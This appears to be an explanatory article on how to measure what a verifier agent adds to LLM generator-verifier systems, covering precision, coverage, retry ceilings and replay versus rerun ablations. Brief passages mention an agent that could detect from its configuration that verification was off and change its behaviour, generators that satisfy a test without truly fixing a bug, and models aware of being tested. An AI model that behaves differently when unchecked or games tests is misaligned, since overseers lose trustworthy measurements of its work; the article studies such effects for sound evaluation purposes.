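# Measuring what a verifier agent contributes: ablation designs with matched test cases

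## Generators, verifiers and what an ablation measures

Many systems built on large language models divide their work between a generator and a verifier. The generator is the model or agent (a model that can take actions, such as running code) that produces an output, for example a program, a proof or an exam answer. The verifier is the model or agent that checks this output before the system releases it. Designers add verifiers because language models make mistakes in fluent, confident prose, and because checking work is often easier than producing it. But a verifier also adds time and expense and makes mistakes of its own, so it is worth measuring how much it contributes. The usual method is an ablation, which means running the system with and without the verifier on the same inputs and comparing the results.

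### From a bug report to a released patch

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) work through the repair of a software bug. The system receives a user's report that a program's timestamps lose their timezone offset, the source code, a failing test that should pass after a good fix, and a suite of older tests that must keep passing. Together these make up one case, meaning one input on which the system runs. The generator plans and makes changes to the file that writes timestamps and the file that reads them. The resulting patch is a draft, which is a generator's output before the verifier has acted on it.

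The system then checks the patch. It applies cleanly and passes the new test, but three older tests fail because they read timestamps in the old format. The edits are each correct alone but wrong in combination. The system goes back to its plan and redoes only the edits that depended on the faulty part. Once the whole suite passes, a model has to judge whether the patch fixes the problem or only satisfies the test that came with the report, because no test can settle that. If the model approves, the system sends out the patch. If the same check rejects an edit three times, the system stops and records which check failed.

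Two of Afoud and Wu's conditions for what counts as verification matter for measurement. The verdict must come from a component other than the one that did the work, and the controlling program must enforce it. If the generator can ignore the verdict, the verifier is only giving advice, and an ablation that removes it measures the effect of advice rather than verification.

A verifier can also accept an incorrect output. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) describes the verifier as a lightweight stand-in for a check that takes too many resources to run every time. In its protein-design example, a fast structure predictor screens the candidates, and AlphaFold 3, which is slower and uses more compute, determines which ones count as successes. *VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) generates mathematics exam questions, and those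 that pass its automatic verifier are still only candidates for a teacher's review. An evaluation of the verifier needs this second, better check, because if the verifier's own verdicts served as the grades, every released output would count as correct.

### What a verifier can do with a draft

A verifier's simplest job is to accept a draft or withhold it. If it withholds the draft, the case ends with no output or goes to a person. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a medical system of this type, in which a verification layer accepts a prediction automatically or defers it for review. Withholding can keep wrong outputs from reaching users, but it cannot produce correct ones.

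A verifier can also choose among several drafts for the same case. Such a system can release an output every time, since one draft always ranks first. However, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that evaluation cannot recover a good solution that is absent from the candidates.

A verifier that can trigger a new attempt gets around that limit, because each rejection gives the generator another chance. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a question-answering protocol in which the verifier can accept an answer, challenge one of the claims behind it or reject it. When the protocol allows retries, a rejection starts a new attempt, and the generator gets a short summary of the failed attempts.

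A verifier can also send back criticism for use in revision. When a draft fails a check in Nguyen and colleagues' exam-question system, the system produces a report and uses it to revise the draft under the same requirement. An engineer at the AI company Anthropic built an evaluator that clicks through a running web application as a user would and returns a list of bugs for the generator to fix. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) combines criticism with selection by using the verifier's feedback to produce repaired candidates and then selecting again from the enlarged pool.

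Finally, the verifier may rewrite the draft. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave a reviewing model the programming problem and another model's solution and told it to return either the original solution or a corrected version. Such a reviewer can repair a wrong draft or break a right one, so it is effectively a second generator. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, point out that if the reviewer is the stronger model, an improvement may arise because it solved the problem afresh, with little help from the draft.

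One system can mix several of these jobs. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, with a flowchart. Aletheia releases a solution that its verifier finds correct, passes one with small flaws to a separate reviser, and sends one with critical flaws back to the generator for a restart. It can also report that it has failed to solve the problem. Removing the verifier from Aletheia would remove all of these functions at once, unless the experimenter chose to keep some of them.

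### Taking the verifier out

The word ablation comes from biology, where it means removing a part of an organism. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used it in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers had designed every component of these systems but didn't know how much each one contributed to the whole. To find out, they could remove one component, keep the rest and compare the results. This works only if the system still runs without that component. A generator does run without its verifier, but the experimenter has to decide what to do with the unchecked drafts, and the simplest choice is to release them all.

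Experimenters call each version of the system an arm, a term from clinical trials. The full arm includes the verifier. The removal arm leaves it out and otherwise matches the full arm as closely as possible.

The verifier's effect is the difference between those two arms. Data from the verifier's own log, such as the number of drafts it rejected, can't measure this effect, because a rejection helps only if the draft was wrong, and how much it helps depends on whether there is a second attempt and whether that attempt is better. The generator may also behave differently when a verifier is present. In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) removed the verification stage from an agent that searches websites for security holes, and acknowledges that the model could read in its own configuration that the stage was off and adjust its behaviour. A log of verdicts would not show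 such an effect, but a comparison of whole systems includes it, whether or not the evaluator wants it included.

Both arms also have to run on the same cases. Some bugs need one changed line, while others need a redesign. If the removal arm happened to get more of the redesigns, its lower score would reflect harder bugs, not the missing verifier. Matched cases also let the experimenter compare the two arms case by case.

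It is hard to remove one component from an agent and keep everything else the same. *VETR* (2026) describes an ablation of a graphics agent that switches off a single refinement stage and leaves the prompts, tools, underlying model and cap on the generator's turns unchanged. The paper acknowledges that total computation still differs between the two versions, because the refinement stage uses computation of its own.

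The removed component may also have more than one function. In Moutesidis's security agent, the verification stage discards false findings and is the only component allowed to raise a severity rating that another rule has capped, so removing it removes both functions. Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *CAM* that developers of multi-agent coding systems mostly disable one whole agent at a time, so the measured difference combines the contributions of everything that agent produced. The objection is fair, but it matters more for explaining the difference than for measuring it. Someone deciding only whether to keep the verifier can use the combined difference, but improving the verifier requires finer-grained ablations.

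### Precision, coverage, correct yield and throughput

A system that may decline to answer needs more than one score. Precision is the share of released outputs that are correct. Coverage is the share of all cases in which the system releases an output. Correct yield is the share of all cases in which it releases a correct output. Throughput is the number of released outputs per unit of time or money.

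Suppose that a generator needs one minute per draft, that a verifier needs one more minute to check it, and that both arms receive the same ten cases:

| System | Released | Correct | Precision | Coverage | Correct yield | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 10 | 7 | 70% | 100% | 70% | 60 per hour |
| Generator with verifier | 6 | 6 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 18 per hour |

The verifier blocked all three wrong drafts and one correct one. Precision went up and the other three measures went down. The verifier would look helpful in a report that gave only precision and harmful in one that gave only correct yield.

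Which system is better depends on how much harm a wrong output does and on what happens to cases that end without an output. Sedoc and colleagues favor precision: they consider a system that answers 60% of questions with near-certainty far more useful than one that answers 90% accurately but cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. That preference makes sense when nobody will check the answer. But if an engineer reads every patch before it goes live, a wrong draft wastes a few minutes, and blocking a correct one may do more harm.

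Other papers use different names for these quantities, mostly from research on selective prediction, which studies systems that may abstain. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives "participation" as another word for coverage. The orthopedic paper uses "selective accuracy" for precision and "deferral rate" for the share of cases the system does not accept. Afoud and Wu sort outcomes into correct answers, silent errors and abstentions, where a silent error is a wrong answer given with no sign that it is wrong.

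Suppose a software team has 200 bug reports, and its generator writes one draft patch for each. Engineers grade the patches by hand and find that 140 are correct and 60 are wrong. If the team releases everything, precision is 70%, coverage is 100% and correct yield is 70%. A verifier that can only withhold patches may raise precision by stopping some of the 60 wrong ones, but it can't increase the number of correct patches released beyond 140, and each correct patch it withholds reduces that number. A verifier that triggers new attempts or sends back criticism might turn some of the 60 wrong patches into correct ones.

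### What the team may want to know

If the team only wants to know how many of the 140 correct patches and how many of the 60 wrong ones get past the verifier, it can use frozen-draft replay. The team stores the 200 drafts once and starts both arms from the stored copies, so random variation in the generator's output cannot affect the comparison. Xiang and colleagues used this method, giving the reviewer the same text that they graded as the writer's solo effort. Replay suits a verifier that withholds, chooses or rewrites drafts. It does not measure any change in how the generator works when a verifier will check its output.

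To measure the verifier's effect on the whole system, the team needs an end-to-end rerun, in which each arm starts with the 200 bug reports and generates its own drafts. The result includes the effects of retries, criticism and changes in the generator's behaviour. Moutesidis ran his comparison this way, starting every run from a clean state with the verification stage on or off. The drawback is noise. A generator may write a different patch each time it sees the same report, so some outcomes will differ between the arms for reasons unrelated to the verifier. If the verifier only withholds finished drafts and the generator works the same way in both arms, replay and rerun should agree apart from that noise. The more the verifier works through retries and criticism, the more the two results can differ.

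Neither design alone shows whether the verifier is worth its cost, because the removal arm is usually cheaper to run. To find out, the team has to record time and money in both arms and add a comparison arm that spends the verifier's budget on something else, such as extra drafts or a stronger generator. Ning and colleagues included a relevant control, in which the reviewing model answered the question directly without seeing the draft. If answering directly works as well as reviewing, the team could send its bug reports straight to the stronger model.

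The answer can also go out of date. The Anthropic engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost on tasks the current model can't do reliably alone, and that which tasks those are changes when a better model arrives. If the team's next generator gets 190 of the 200 patches right, the verifier will have ten wrong drafts to catch instead of 60, and each check will cost as much as before.

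## How a verifier changes quality and coverage

Three numbers determine how a simple accept-or-withhold verifier affects a system. Generator accuracy, p, is the share of drafts that are correct. The true acceptance rate, t, is the share of correct drafts that the verifier accepts. The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong drafts it accepts. A perfect verifier would have t = 1 and f = 0, and a coin flip would have t = f = 0.5.

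### One draft per case

The software team's generator wrote 140 correct patches for its 200 bug reports, so p = 0.7. If the verifier accepts 126 of those 140 patches and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, then t = 0.9 and f = 0.2. The system releases 138 patches, and precision is 126 out of 138, or 91.3%, compared with 70% without the verifier. Coverage drops from 100% to 69% because the verifier withholds 48 wrong patches and 14 correct ones. Losing those 14 correct patches lowers correct yield from 70% to 63%.

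The same calculation works for any values. A draft is correct and passes the verifier with probability a = tp, which is 0.63 here. It is wrong and passes with probability f(1 − p), which is 0.06. The probability that a draft passes is the sum, s = tp + f(1 − p) = 0.69. With one draft per case, s is the coverage, a is the correct yield and a/s is the precision.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) expresses the effect on precision in odds, the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. Before checking, the odds are 140 to 60, or 2.33. The verifier passes a share t of the correct drafts and a share f of the wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds by t/f. Here t/f is 4.5, which raises the odds to 10.5, or 126 to 12. Precision goes up only if t is larger than f. A verifier that withheld drafts at random would have t = f and leave precision unchanged. For a team that cares mostly about precision, reducing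 f usually does more than raising t. Halving f to 0.1 would double the odds, while raising t from 0.9 to 1 would improve them by only a ninth.

A pure filter cannot raise correct yield, whatever the values of t and f, which is why the team's limit is 140 correct patches. Correct yield after filtering is tp, which cannot exceed p because t is at most 1, and the loss is exactly (1 − t)p. This holds case by case, however the errors are distributed. If a frozen-draft replay shows a pure filter raising correct yield, the grading or the bookkeeping contains a mistake.

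The loss can be large in practice. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed a coding agent's attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. With one attempt per bug and no filter, the agent resolved 32.5% of them. When the system submitted only the patches that a language model scored at 0.5 or higher, this fell to 25.1%. The share of correct patches that the filter passed, t, was therefore 25.1/32.5, or about 77%.

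### Retries and the precision ceiling

Now let the system try again after each rejection, up to N attempts. Assume for the moment that every case is equally hard and that each attempt is a fresh draw. A second attempt takes place with probability 1 − s, and it produces a correct release with the same probability a as the first. Adding up the attempts gives

correct yield = a + (1 − s)a + (1 − s)²a + … + (1 − s)^(N−1)a = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

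The factor in the large brackets is the coverage, the chance that at least one of N drafts passes. The factor a/s is the precision, which doesn't depend on N. Iyengar derives the same formula for a system that writes all N drafts at once and submits one of the accepted drafts at random. The two systems have the same success rate because the order in which the drafts arrive doesn't matter.

For the team, 62 bug reports go to a second attempt. About 43 of the new patches pass the verifier, of which 39 are correct and four are wrong. This raises coverage to 90.4% and correct yield to 82.5%, with an average of 1.31 attempts per case. A third attempt raises coverage to 97.0% and correct yield to 88.6%. Compared with using no verifier, the team delivers 14 fewer correct patches when the verifier can only withhold patches, but about 25 more when a single retry is allowed.

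Unlimited retries would raise coverage to 100% and correct yield to a/s, or 91.3%. Correct yield can't go higher because the verifier accepts some wrong drafts at every attempt, in the same proportion to the correct ones. This ceiling is higher than the generator's own accuracy whenever t is larger than f, so even a poor verifier can raise correct yield if the system allows enough attempts and the cases are alike.

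Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew attention to the ceiling on what weak models can gain from repeated attempts, at a time when many researchers hoped such attempts would let them match strong models. They had models write short programs for the HumanEval benchmark, used its original unit tests as the verifier, and graded the programs with a much longer set of tests. For many of the weaker models, the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, and no number of retries could close that gap.

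When a system can retry, false rejections reduce throughput, and they also reduce precision if f is above zero. Each rejected correct draft gives a wrong one another chance to pass, so the ceiling depends on t as well as f. If the team's verifier accepted only 45% of correct patches, the ceiling would fall from 91.3% to 84%. Han (2026) writes in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that false rejections reduce throughput but not precision. That is true only if f is zero, because then no wrong draft can pass however often the system tries. Han's fuller model, which allows for false rejections, also includes the loss of precision.

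### Easy and hard cases

Real cases differ in difficulty, and the formula for equal cases then gives answers that are too optimistic. Take a different set of 200 bug reports, 100 of them easy, with p = 0.9, and 100 hard, with p = 0.2. The verifier still has t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 on both kinds. The expected results of successive attempts are:

| Attempt | Correct patches released | Wrong patches released | Precision of that attempt |
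|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.0 | 18.0 | 84.6% |
| Second | 25.7 | 10.9 | 70.2% |
| Third | 10.2 | 7.0 | 59.2% |
| All later ones | 15.7 | 13.5 | 53.7% |

Pooled precision is 84.6% with one attempt and falls to 75.3% with unlimited retries, although neither the generator nor the verifier gets worse. It falls because retries add mostly hard cases, where only 52.9% of accepted patches are correct, compared with 97.6% for easy cases. The first attempt produces an accepted patch for 83 of the easy cases but only 34 of the hard ones, so four fifths of the cases that go to a second attempt are hard. Retrying until every case has an accepted patch gives easy and hard cases equal weight, so pooled precision becomes the average of their two rates, 75.3%.

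An estimate based only on the average accuracy of 55% would put the ceiling at 84.6%, which is nine points too high. Retries raise the correct yield from 49.5% after one attempt to 75.3%, compared with 55% for releasing every first draft. But they also raise the number of wrong patches released from 18 to about 49.

Problems in real benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. Iyengar reports that the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them at least once. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Stroebl and colleagues found that differences in difficulty also affect precision. HumanEval problems were mostly either easy or hard for a given model, and programs that had taken more attempts were more likely to be wrong.

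### How costly a wrong output has to be

A short calculation gives the amount of harm at which a filter becomes worth using. Let a correct output be worth 1, let a wrong one cost c, and count a case without an output as 0. Ignore the cost of running the verifier. Releasing everything is worth p − c(1 − p) per case, and filtering is worth tp − cf(1 − p). Filtering is better when

c > (1 − t)p / ((1 − f)(1 − p)).

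The right-hand side is the number of correct drafts the verifier withholds for each wrong draft it withholds. For the original 200 bug reports, it is 14/48, or about 0.29. The filter is worth having if a wrong patch does more than 0.29 times as much harm as a correct patch does good. This ratio of harm to good may well be below 0.29 for a team whose engineers read every patch before it goes live, but it is almost certainly higher for a team that ships patches unread.

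The filtered system releases 10.5 correct patches for each wrong one, so the team should release nothing if a wrong patch does more than 10.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Without the verifier, this upper limit is 2.33. When the ratio of harm to benefit is between 2.33 and 10.5, the system is worth running only with the verifier.

The team can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop retrying. In the set of easy and hard cases, suppose that a wrong patch does twice as much harm as a correct one does good. The second attempt adds 25.7 correct patches and 10.9 wrong ones, a net gain equivalent to about 4 correct patches. The third adds 10.2 correct and 7.0 wrong, a net loss of about the same size. The team should therefore stop after two attempts, even if computing were free. Stroebl and colleagues ran this experiment on HumanEval with several values of this harm-to-benefit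 ratio, c. At c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models they plotted. In some cases it was zero, because even the first accepted program was too likely to be wrong.

### Error rates of real verifiers

Published measurements of t and f vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the verifiers that developers use to reward models during training, where there is usually an answer key or a test suite. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for instance when the model writes "1/2" and the key has "0.5". Language models used as verifiers tend to accept too many wrong answers, but there are exceptions. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

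*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write a checking program for each of 222 agent tasks, then ran the programs on solutions the models hadn't seen. Depending on the model, the programs accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and between 3.7% and 20.8% of invalid ones. For all 19 models, the programs rejected valid solutions at a higher rate than they accepted invalid ones.

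The table applies some of these rates to a generator with p = 0.7 and one attempt per case. The last column is the break-even value of c.

| Verifier | Source | t | f | Precision | Correct yield | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | Gupta and Joshi | 89.6% | 0% | 100% | 62.7% | 0.24 |
| Language model, mathematics | Gupta and Joshi | 83.8% | 33.6% | 85.3% | 58.7% | 0.57 |
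| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | Gupta and Joshi | 60.8% | 2.0% | 98.6% | 42.6% | 0.93 |
| One of eight language models at random, mathematics | Iyengar | 93.1% | 50.7% | 81.1% | 65.2% | 0.33 |
| Program written by GPT-6-astra, agent tasks | Yin and colleagues | 67.4% | 5.4% | 96.7% | 47.2% | 0.80 |
| Program written by Claude Opus 4.8, agent tasks | Yin and colleagues | 67.7% | 13.7% | 92.0% | 47.4% | 0.87 |

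The verifiers with the highest precision aren't always the best choice. AceMath-7B-RM would give the team almost perfect precision but withhold nearly as many correct patches as wrong ones. The eight language models let through half of all wrong answers, yet filtering with them is worthwhile at a much lower c because they reject so few correct answers. These rows compare different tasks, so they should not be read as a ranking. In particular, the researchers constructed the wrong solutions in *VerifierBench*, including deliberate attacks, and a generator's natural mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

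The benefit of retries also depends on how false rejections are spread across tasks, which an average value of t doesn't show. In the records that Yin and colleagues examined in detail, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. For a task that involved submitting a credit card application, GPT-6-astra wrote a checking program with a list of permitted tools and left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions. Retrying doesn't help in such a case. Suppose the software team's t of 0.9 arose because the verifier accepted every correct patch for 180 bug reports and none for the other 20. Coverage could still reach 100% if enough wrong patches passed, but no number of retries would produce a correct release for those 20.

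Tests that language models write for code can fail in much the same way. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes an audit of 30 coding tasks whose tests had needed revision. Before the revision, the tests rejected 68.0% of one model's correct patches and 80.9% of another's, often because they required details specific to one solution. Revising the tests cut false rejections by 34.0 and 32.0 percentage points but raised false acceptances by 16.2 and 17.5 points. Because the audit covered only tasks with revised tests, these error rates are probably higher than for model-written tests in general.

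Verifiers can perform very differently on the same task, even with identical inputs and instructions. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested models on financial statements, some clean and some with planted errors. Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 detectable errors and raised no false alarms on 43 clean statements, while Gemma 3 27B rejected 20.9% of the clean statements and Llama 4 Scout rejected 83.7%. Gemma and Llama usually got the arithmetic right, but they mistook real discrepancies between figures in the simplified statements for accounting errors.

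### Rates that change with the case and the generator

This section has so far treated t and f as fixed properties of a verifier. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested that assumption by having 15 models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The true acceptance rate rose steadily as problems got easier. Gupta and Joshi's summary of the study gives a false rejection rate of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. One reason is that a model often checks an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the results. On hard problems its own solution is more often wrong, which leads it to reject correct answers.

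The false acceptance rate showed no clear trend with difficulty in those experiments. In Iyengar's data, however, the language model that screened patches for SWE-bench was more lenient on easy bugs, and accounting for such differences between bugs cut his forecast error from 5.35 to 2.74 percentage points. Either way, the earlier example of easy and hard cases used a favorable value of t for the hard cases, 0.9. If t were 0.51 on those cases, unlimited retries would end at a precision of 68% instead of 75.3%.

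The strength of the generator has an even larger effect on f. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematical solutions, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of the wrong ones by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong models tend to make an early mistake and reason consistently from it. Iyengar found a similar trend with unit tests, which don't evaluate the reasoning. HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Most of these models are several generations old, so the trend is more useful than the exact numbers.

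Stroebl and colleagues reported that weaker models produce more false positives, which seems like the opposite finding, but they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. That share depends on p as well as f. A weak generator writes so many wrong programs that they can make up a large share of the passing programs even if few of them pass. If t = 1, 17% of passing programs are wrong for a generator with p = 0.2 and f = 0.05, compared with 3% for one with p = 0.9 and f = 0.3, even though each wrong program from the second generator is six times as likely to pass.

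A verifier may have particular trouble with mistakes that resemble its own. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. Han concludes that f should be measured on mistakes made by the generator the verifier will check. Testing on planted errors or another model's errors can make a verifier look much better than it will be in use.

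A verifier's measured contribution applies to one generator and one mix of cases. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to verify answers from a range of generators on 181 mathematics problems, and compared the accuracy of all answers with that of the accepted ones. Accuracy rose most for weak-to-medium generators. Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma2-27B across all answers, but only 2.5 points less accurate across accepted answers. An ablation with Gemma2-9B would therefore have shown a considerably larger effect for the same verifier than one with Gemma2-27B.

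The software team will face this when it moves to the generator that gets 190 of its 200 patches right. If t and f stayed the same, the verifier would withhold 19 correct patches to stop eight wrong ones, and the break-even penalty would rise from 0.29 to about 2.4. If the new generator's mistakes were also harder to spot and f rose to 0.5, the verifier would stop only five wrong patches. Filtering would then be worthwhile only if a wrong patch did more than 3.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

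## Giving both arms the same cases and drafts

The calculations so far used known values of t and f. To measure these values, or a verifier's effect on a whole system, an experimenter must first decide how much the two arms should share.

### Four levels of matching

The loosest form of matching is to draw both arms' cases from the same source. The software team could split its 200 bug reports at random and give 100 to each arm. Neither arm has an advantage on average, but one will probably get easier bugs by luck. With 100 reports per arm, chance would typically shift the difference in correct yield by about seven percentage points, which is as large as the effect of the team's accept-or-withhold verifier. This design makes sense mainly when the system can handle each case only once, as with a live customer.

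At the next level, both arms get all 200 reports, so neither can get an easier set by chance. But the generator is a coding agent, which also reads a repository, runs tests and may search the web. If the full arm runs first and leaves edited files behind, the removal arm faces a different problem.

A stricter design therefore also gives both arms the same starting state by restoring a saved copy of the files, databases and tools before each run. The arms can still diverge before the verifier acts, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) describes market simulations that recorded a random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices. The seed controlled the starting conditions and the order in which the agents acted, but not the text the models generated. The paper therefore treats its paired results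 as differences under matched configurations, with some sampling noise remaining.

With the strictest matching, both arms start from the same stored drafts, so they can't differ until the verifier acts. How strictly to match the arms depends on whether the team wants to include the verifier's influence on how the generator writes.

### Frozen-draft replay

Frozen-draft replay has five steps:

1. Run the generator once on each case. Save the draft together with everything the verifier would normally see, such as the bug report, the changed files and the test output.
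2. Compute a hash of each saved file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. Record it with the model version and settings.
3. Grade every draft before any filtering, without showing the grader the verifier's verdicts. These grades are the removal arm's result.
4. Confirm that the hashes still match, run the verifier on the stored drafts and save its verdicts.
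5. Apply the acceptance rule and score what the full arm releases. If the verifier rewrites drafts, grade the new versions as well.

A verifier that only withholds drafts needs no second round of grading, since every patch it releases already has a grade. The team can read t and f directly from the results.

The same method works for one stage of a longer pipeline. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a mathematical proof as small blocks and checks each block for errors. A later stage, the calibrator, decides which objections apply to the original proof. To measure the calibrator's judgement, the researchers replaced it with a version that had to treat every objection as valid. They confirmed that both versions received identical objections in all 1,600 pairs of runs. Without the calibrator's judgement, the system did worse than a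 model that read the whole proof and graded its steps. Since the earlier stages had not changed, the loss must have come from removing that judgement. Another ablation removed the check that compares each rewritten proof with the original. It needed new rewrites, because replay can reuse only work done before the component under test, and this check determines which rewrites reach the later stages.

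*FactReview* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a system that reviews scientific papers. The researchers kept the claims and evidence the same but replaced the rule-based program that decided each claim's status with a language model. The rate of false support rose from 6.8% to 12.4%.

Replay can mismeasure a verifier if the stored material is incomplete. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested verifiers on frozen trajectories, which are stored records of an agent's actions and their results. They showed each verifier the full record and a version with some detail hidden. When one high-level action replaced several tool operations, 31.0% of the previously correct verdicts became wrong or unusable. If the team's verifier normally reads the test output and the replay gives it only the patch, the replay will probably underestimate the verifier.

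Sheshanarayana and Goli required every pair of records to pass four checks, which the team could adapt to stored patches:

- Both versions come from the same task and the same stored run.
- Nobody reruns the agent, its tools or its environment while preparing them.
- Each hidden passage keeps an exact link to the original events, so that restoring it brings back the original text and not a reconstruction.
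- The preparation follows fixed rules and makes no use of the correct answers.

The checks make sure that only the visible evidence differs, but a verifier can also give different verdicts on the same evidence. In a smaller experiment with two models, Sheshanarayana and Goli reran the verifier on cases where hiding detail had led to a failure. Between 22.5% and 33.1% of the new verdicts were correct, even though none of the hidden detail had been restored and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was zero. Verdicts can still vary when the drafts are replayed, so the team should run its verifier several times on each stored patch.

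### Revising identical drafts

When a verifier sends back criticism, the result depends on how well the generator uses it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, studied this with a verifier that makes no mistakes. A model had to write a text that had an exact number of words and included certain phrases. After each draft, a program reported the word count, how many words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. The model could revise up to eight times.

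Some models did far better than others, possibly because they started with better drafts. To test this, the researchers paired Llama 3.1 8B with each of three other small open models. Both models in a pair revised the same 240 first drafts by Llama and then the same 240 by the other model. The table gives the share of final texts that met every requirement.

| Other model | Llama's drafts, revised by Llama | Llama's drafts, revised by the other model | Other model's drafts, revised by Llama | Other model's drafts, revised by that model |
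|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 76.2% | 17.1% | 84.6% | 15.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.2% | 33.8% | 81.2% | 25.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 76.2% | 12.9% | 85.4% | 8.3% |

Llama's lead ranged from 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points, so better first drafts can't explain it. Llama did slightly better with the other models' drafts than with its own, but those differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Leaving out the few drafts that were already right hardly changed the gaps.

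The comparison does not fully isolate the models, because each one kept its own prompt format. In a separate test, switching Llama from its usual format to plain text lowered its success rate on these length tasks from 79.0% to 47.7%. The gaps are also much smaller among the strongest models in the study. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both succeeded on at least 99% of the length tasks.

A small effect in a verifier ablation doesn't prove that the verifier's criticism is poor. With GLM-4 9B as the generator, removing even a perfect verifier would have made little difference, because GLM seldom managed to act on its reports. The team can find out whether the verifier or the generator is at fault by giving the same stored drafts and criticism to a second generator.

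Jiang and colleagues also had trouble producing the same text twice. They ran the small models on their own machines and had them always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), which should make the output repeatable. But when they tried to speed up Llama by processing four cases at a time, the outputs for seven of eight test cases no longer matched the original runs, and they abandoned the attempt. This probably happened because token probabilities shift slightly with the computing setup. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured such shifts across chips and batch sizes and found that they were largest for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. One different token early in a draft can change everything after it, so storing drafts is safer than relying on regenerating them.

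### End-to-end reruns

In an end-to-end rerun, the team runs the full arm and the removal arm on each case, from the bug report to the final output, giving each arm a fresh copy of the same starting state. A grader then scores the mixed outputs without knowing which arm produced each one. The difference in scores between the arms estimates the verifier's total effect.

A verifier's effect can include a substantial change in how the generator works. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote research papers with or without a reviewing model to score their drafts. When the agents had a repository of real results to draw on, those with a reviewer computed more numbers. The error rate per number did not rise consistently, but the papers had more errors in total because they contained more numbers. If the researchers had written the papers once and replayed them with and without the reviewer,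 both arms would have had the same numbers, and the comparison would not have shown this effect.

Prompt wording alone can also change how a generator works. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports that prompts stressing caution made the open model GPT-OSS-20B reason for longer and hedge more, with modest gains in accuracy at its highest reasoning setting. Telling a generator that a verifier will check its work may have a similar effect.

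The extra noise in a rerun can be large. Suppose all 200 bug reports are equally hard and the generator works the same way in both arms. In replay, the arms differ in correct yield only on the 14 correct patches that the verifier withholds. In a rerun, we would expect the arms to differ on about 90 cases. Only the removal arm would deliver a correct patch in 52 of these, and only the full arm in the other 38. The expected difference is still 14, but it is much harder to detect among so many chance differences. Real bugs vary in difficulty, which makes the two arms agree more often, but much of the extra noise remains.

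Stable totals can hide this variation. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same 43 software requirements. The model's overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements.

The team can also combine the two designs to separate the effect of expecting a check from the effect of the verdicts. It generates one set of drafts with a prompt that mentions the verifier and another with a prompt that doesn't, and grades both sets before filtering. Suppose mentioning the verifier raises the number of correct patches from 140 to 150, and the verifier then withholds 15 of them. Replay on the drafts whose prompt mentioned the verifier would show a loss of 15 correct patches, while a rerun would show a loss of only five, from 140 to 135. If the generator improved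 enough, a rerun could show a gain in correct patches from a verifier that only filters, which is impossible in replay.

### Branching at the first verdict

The replay described so far ends when the verifier has judged each stored draft once. A system with retries or criticism then produces new drafts, which exist only in the full arm. The two arms can still share everything up to the first verdict. The team generates one draft per case and saves the complete state, including the files, the conversation and the remaining budget. The removal arm releases the draft, while the full arm passes it to the verifier and continues from there.

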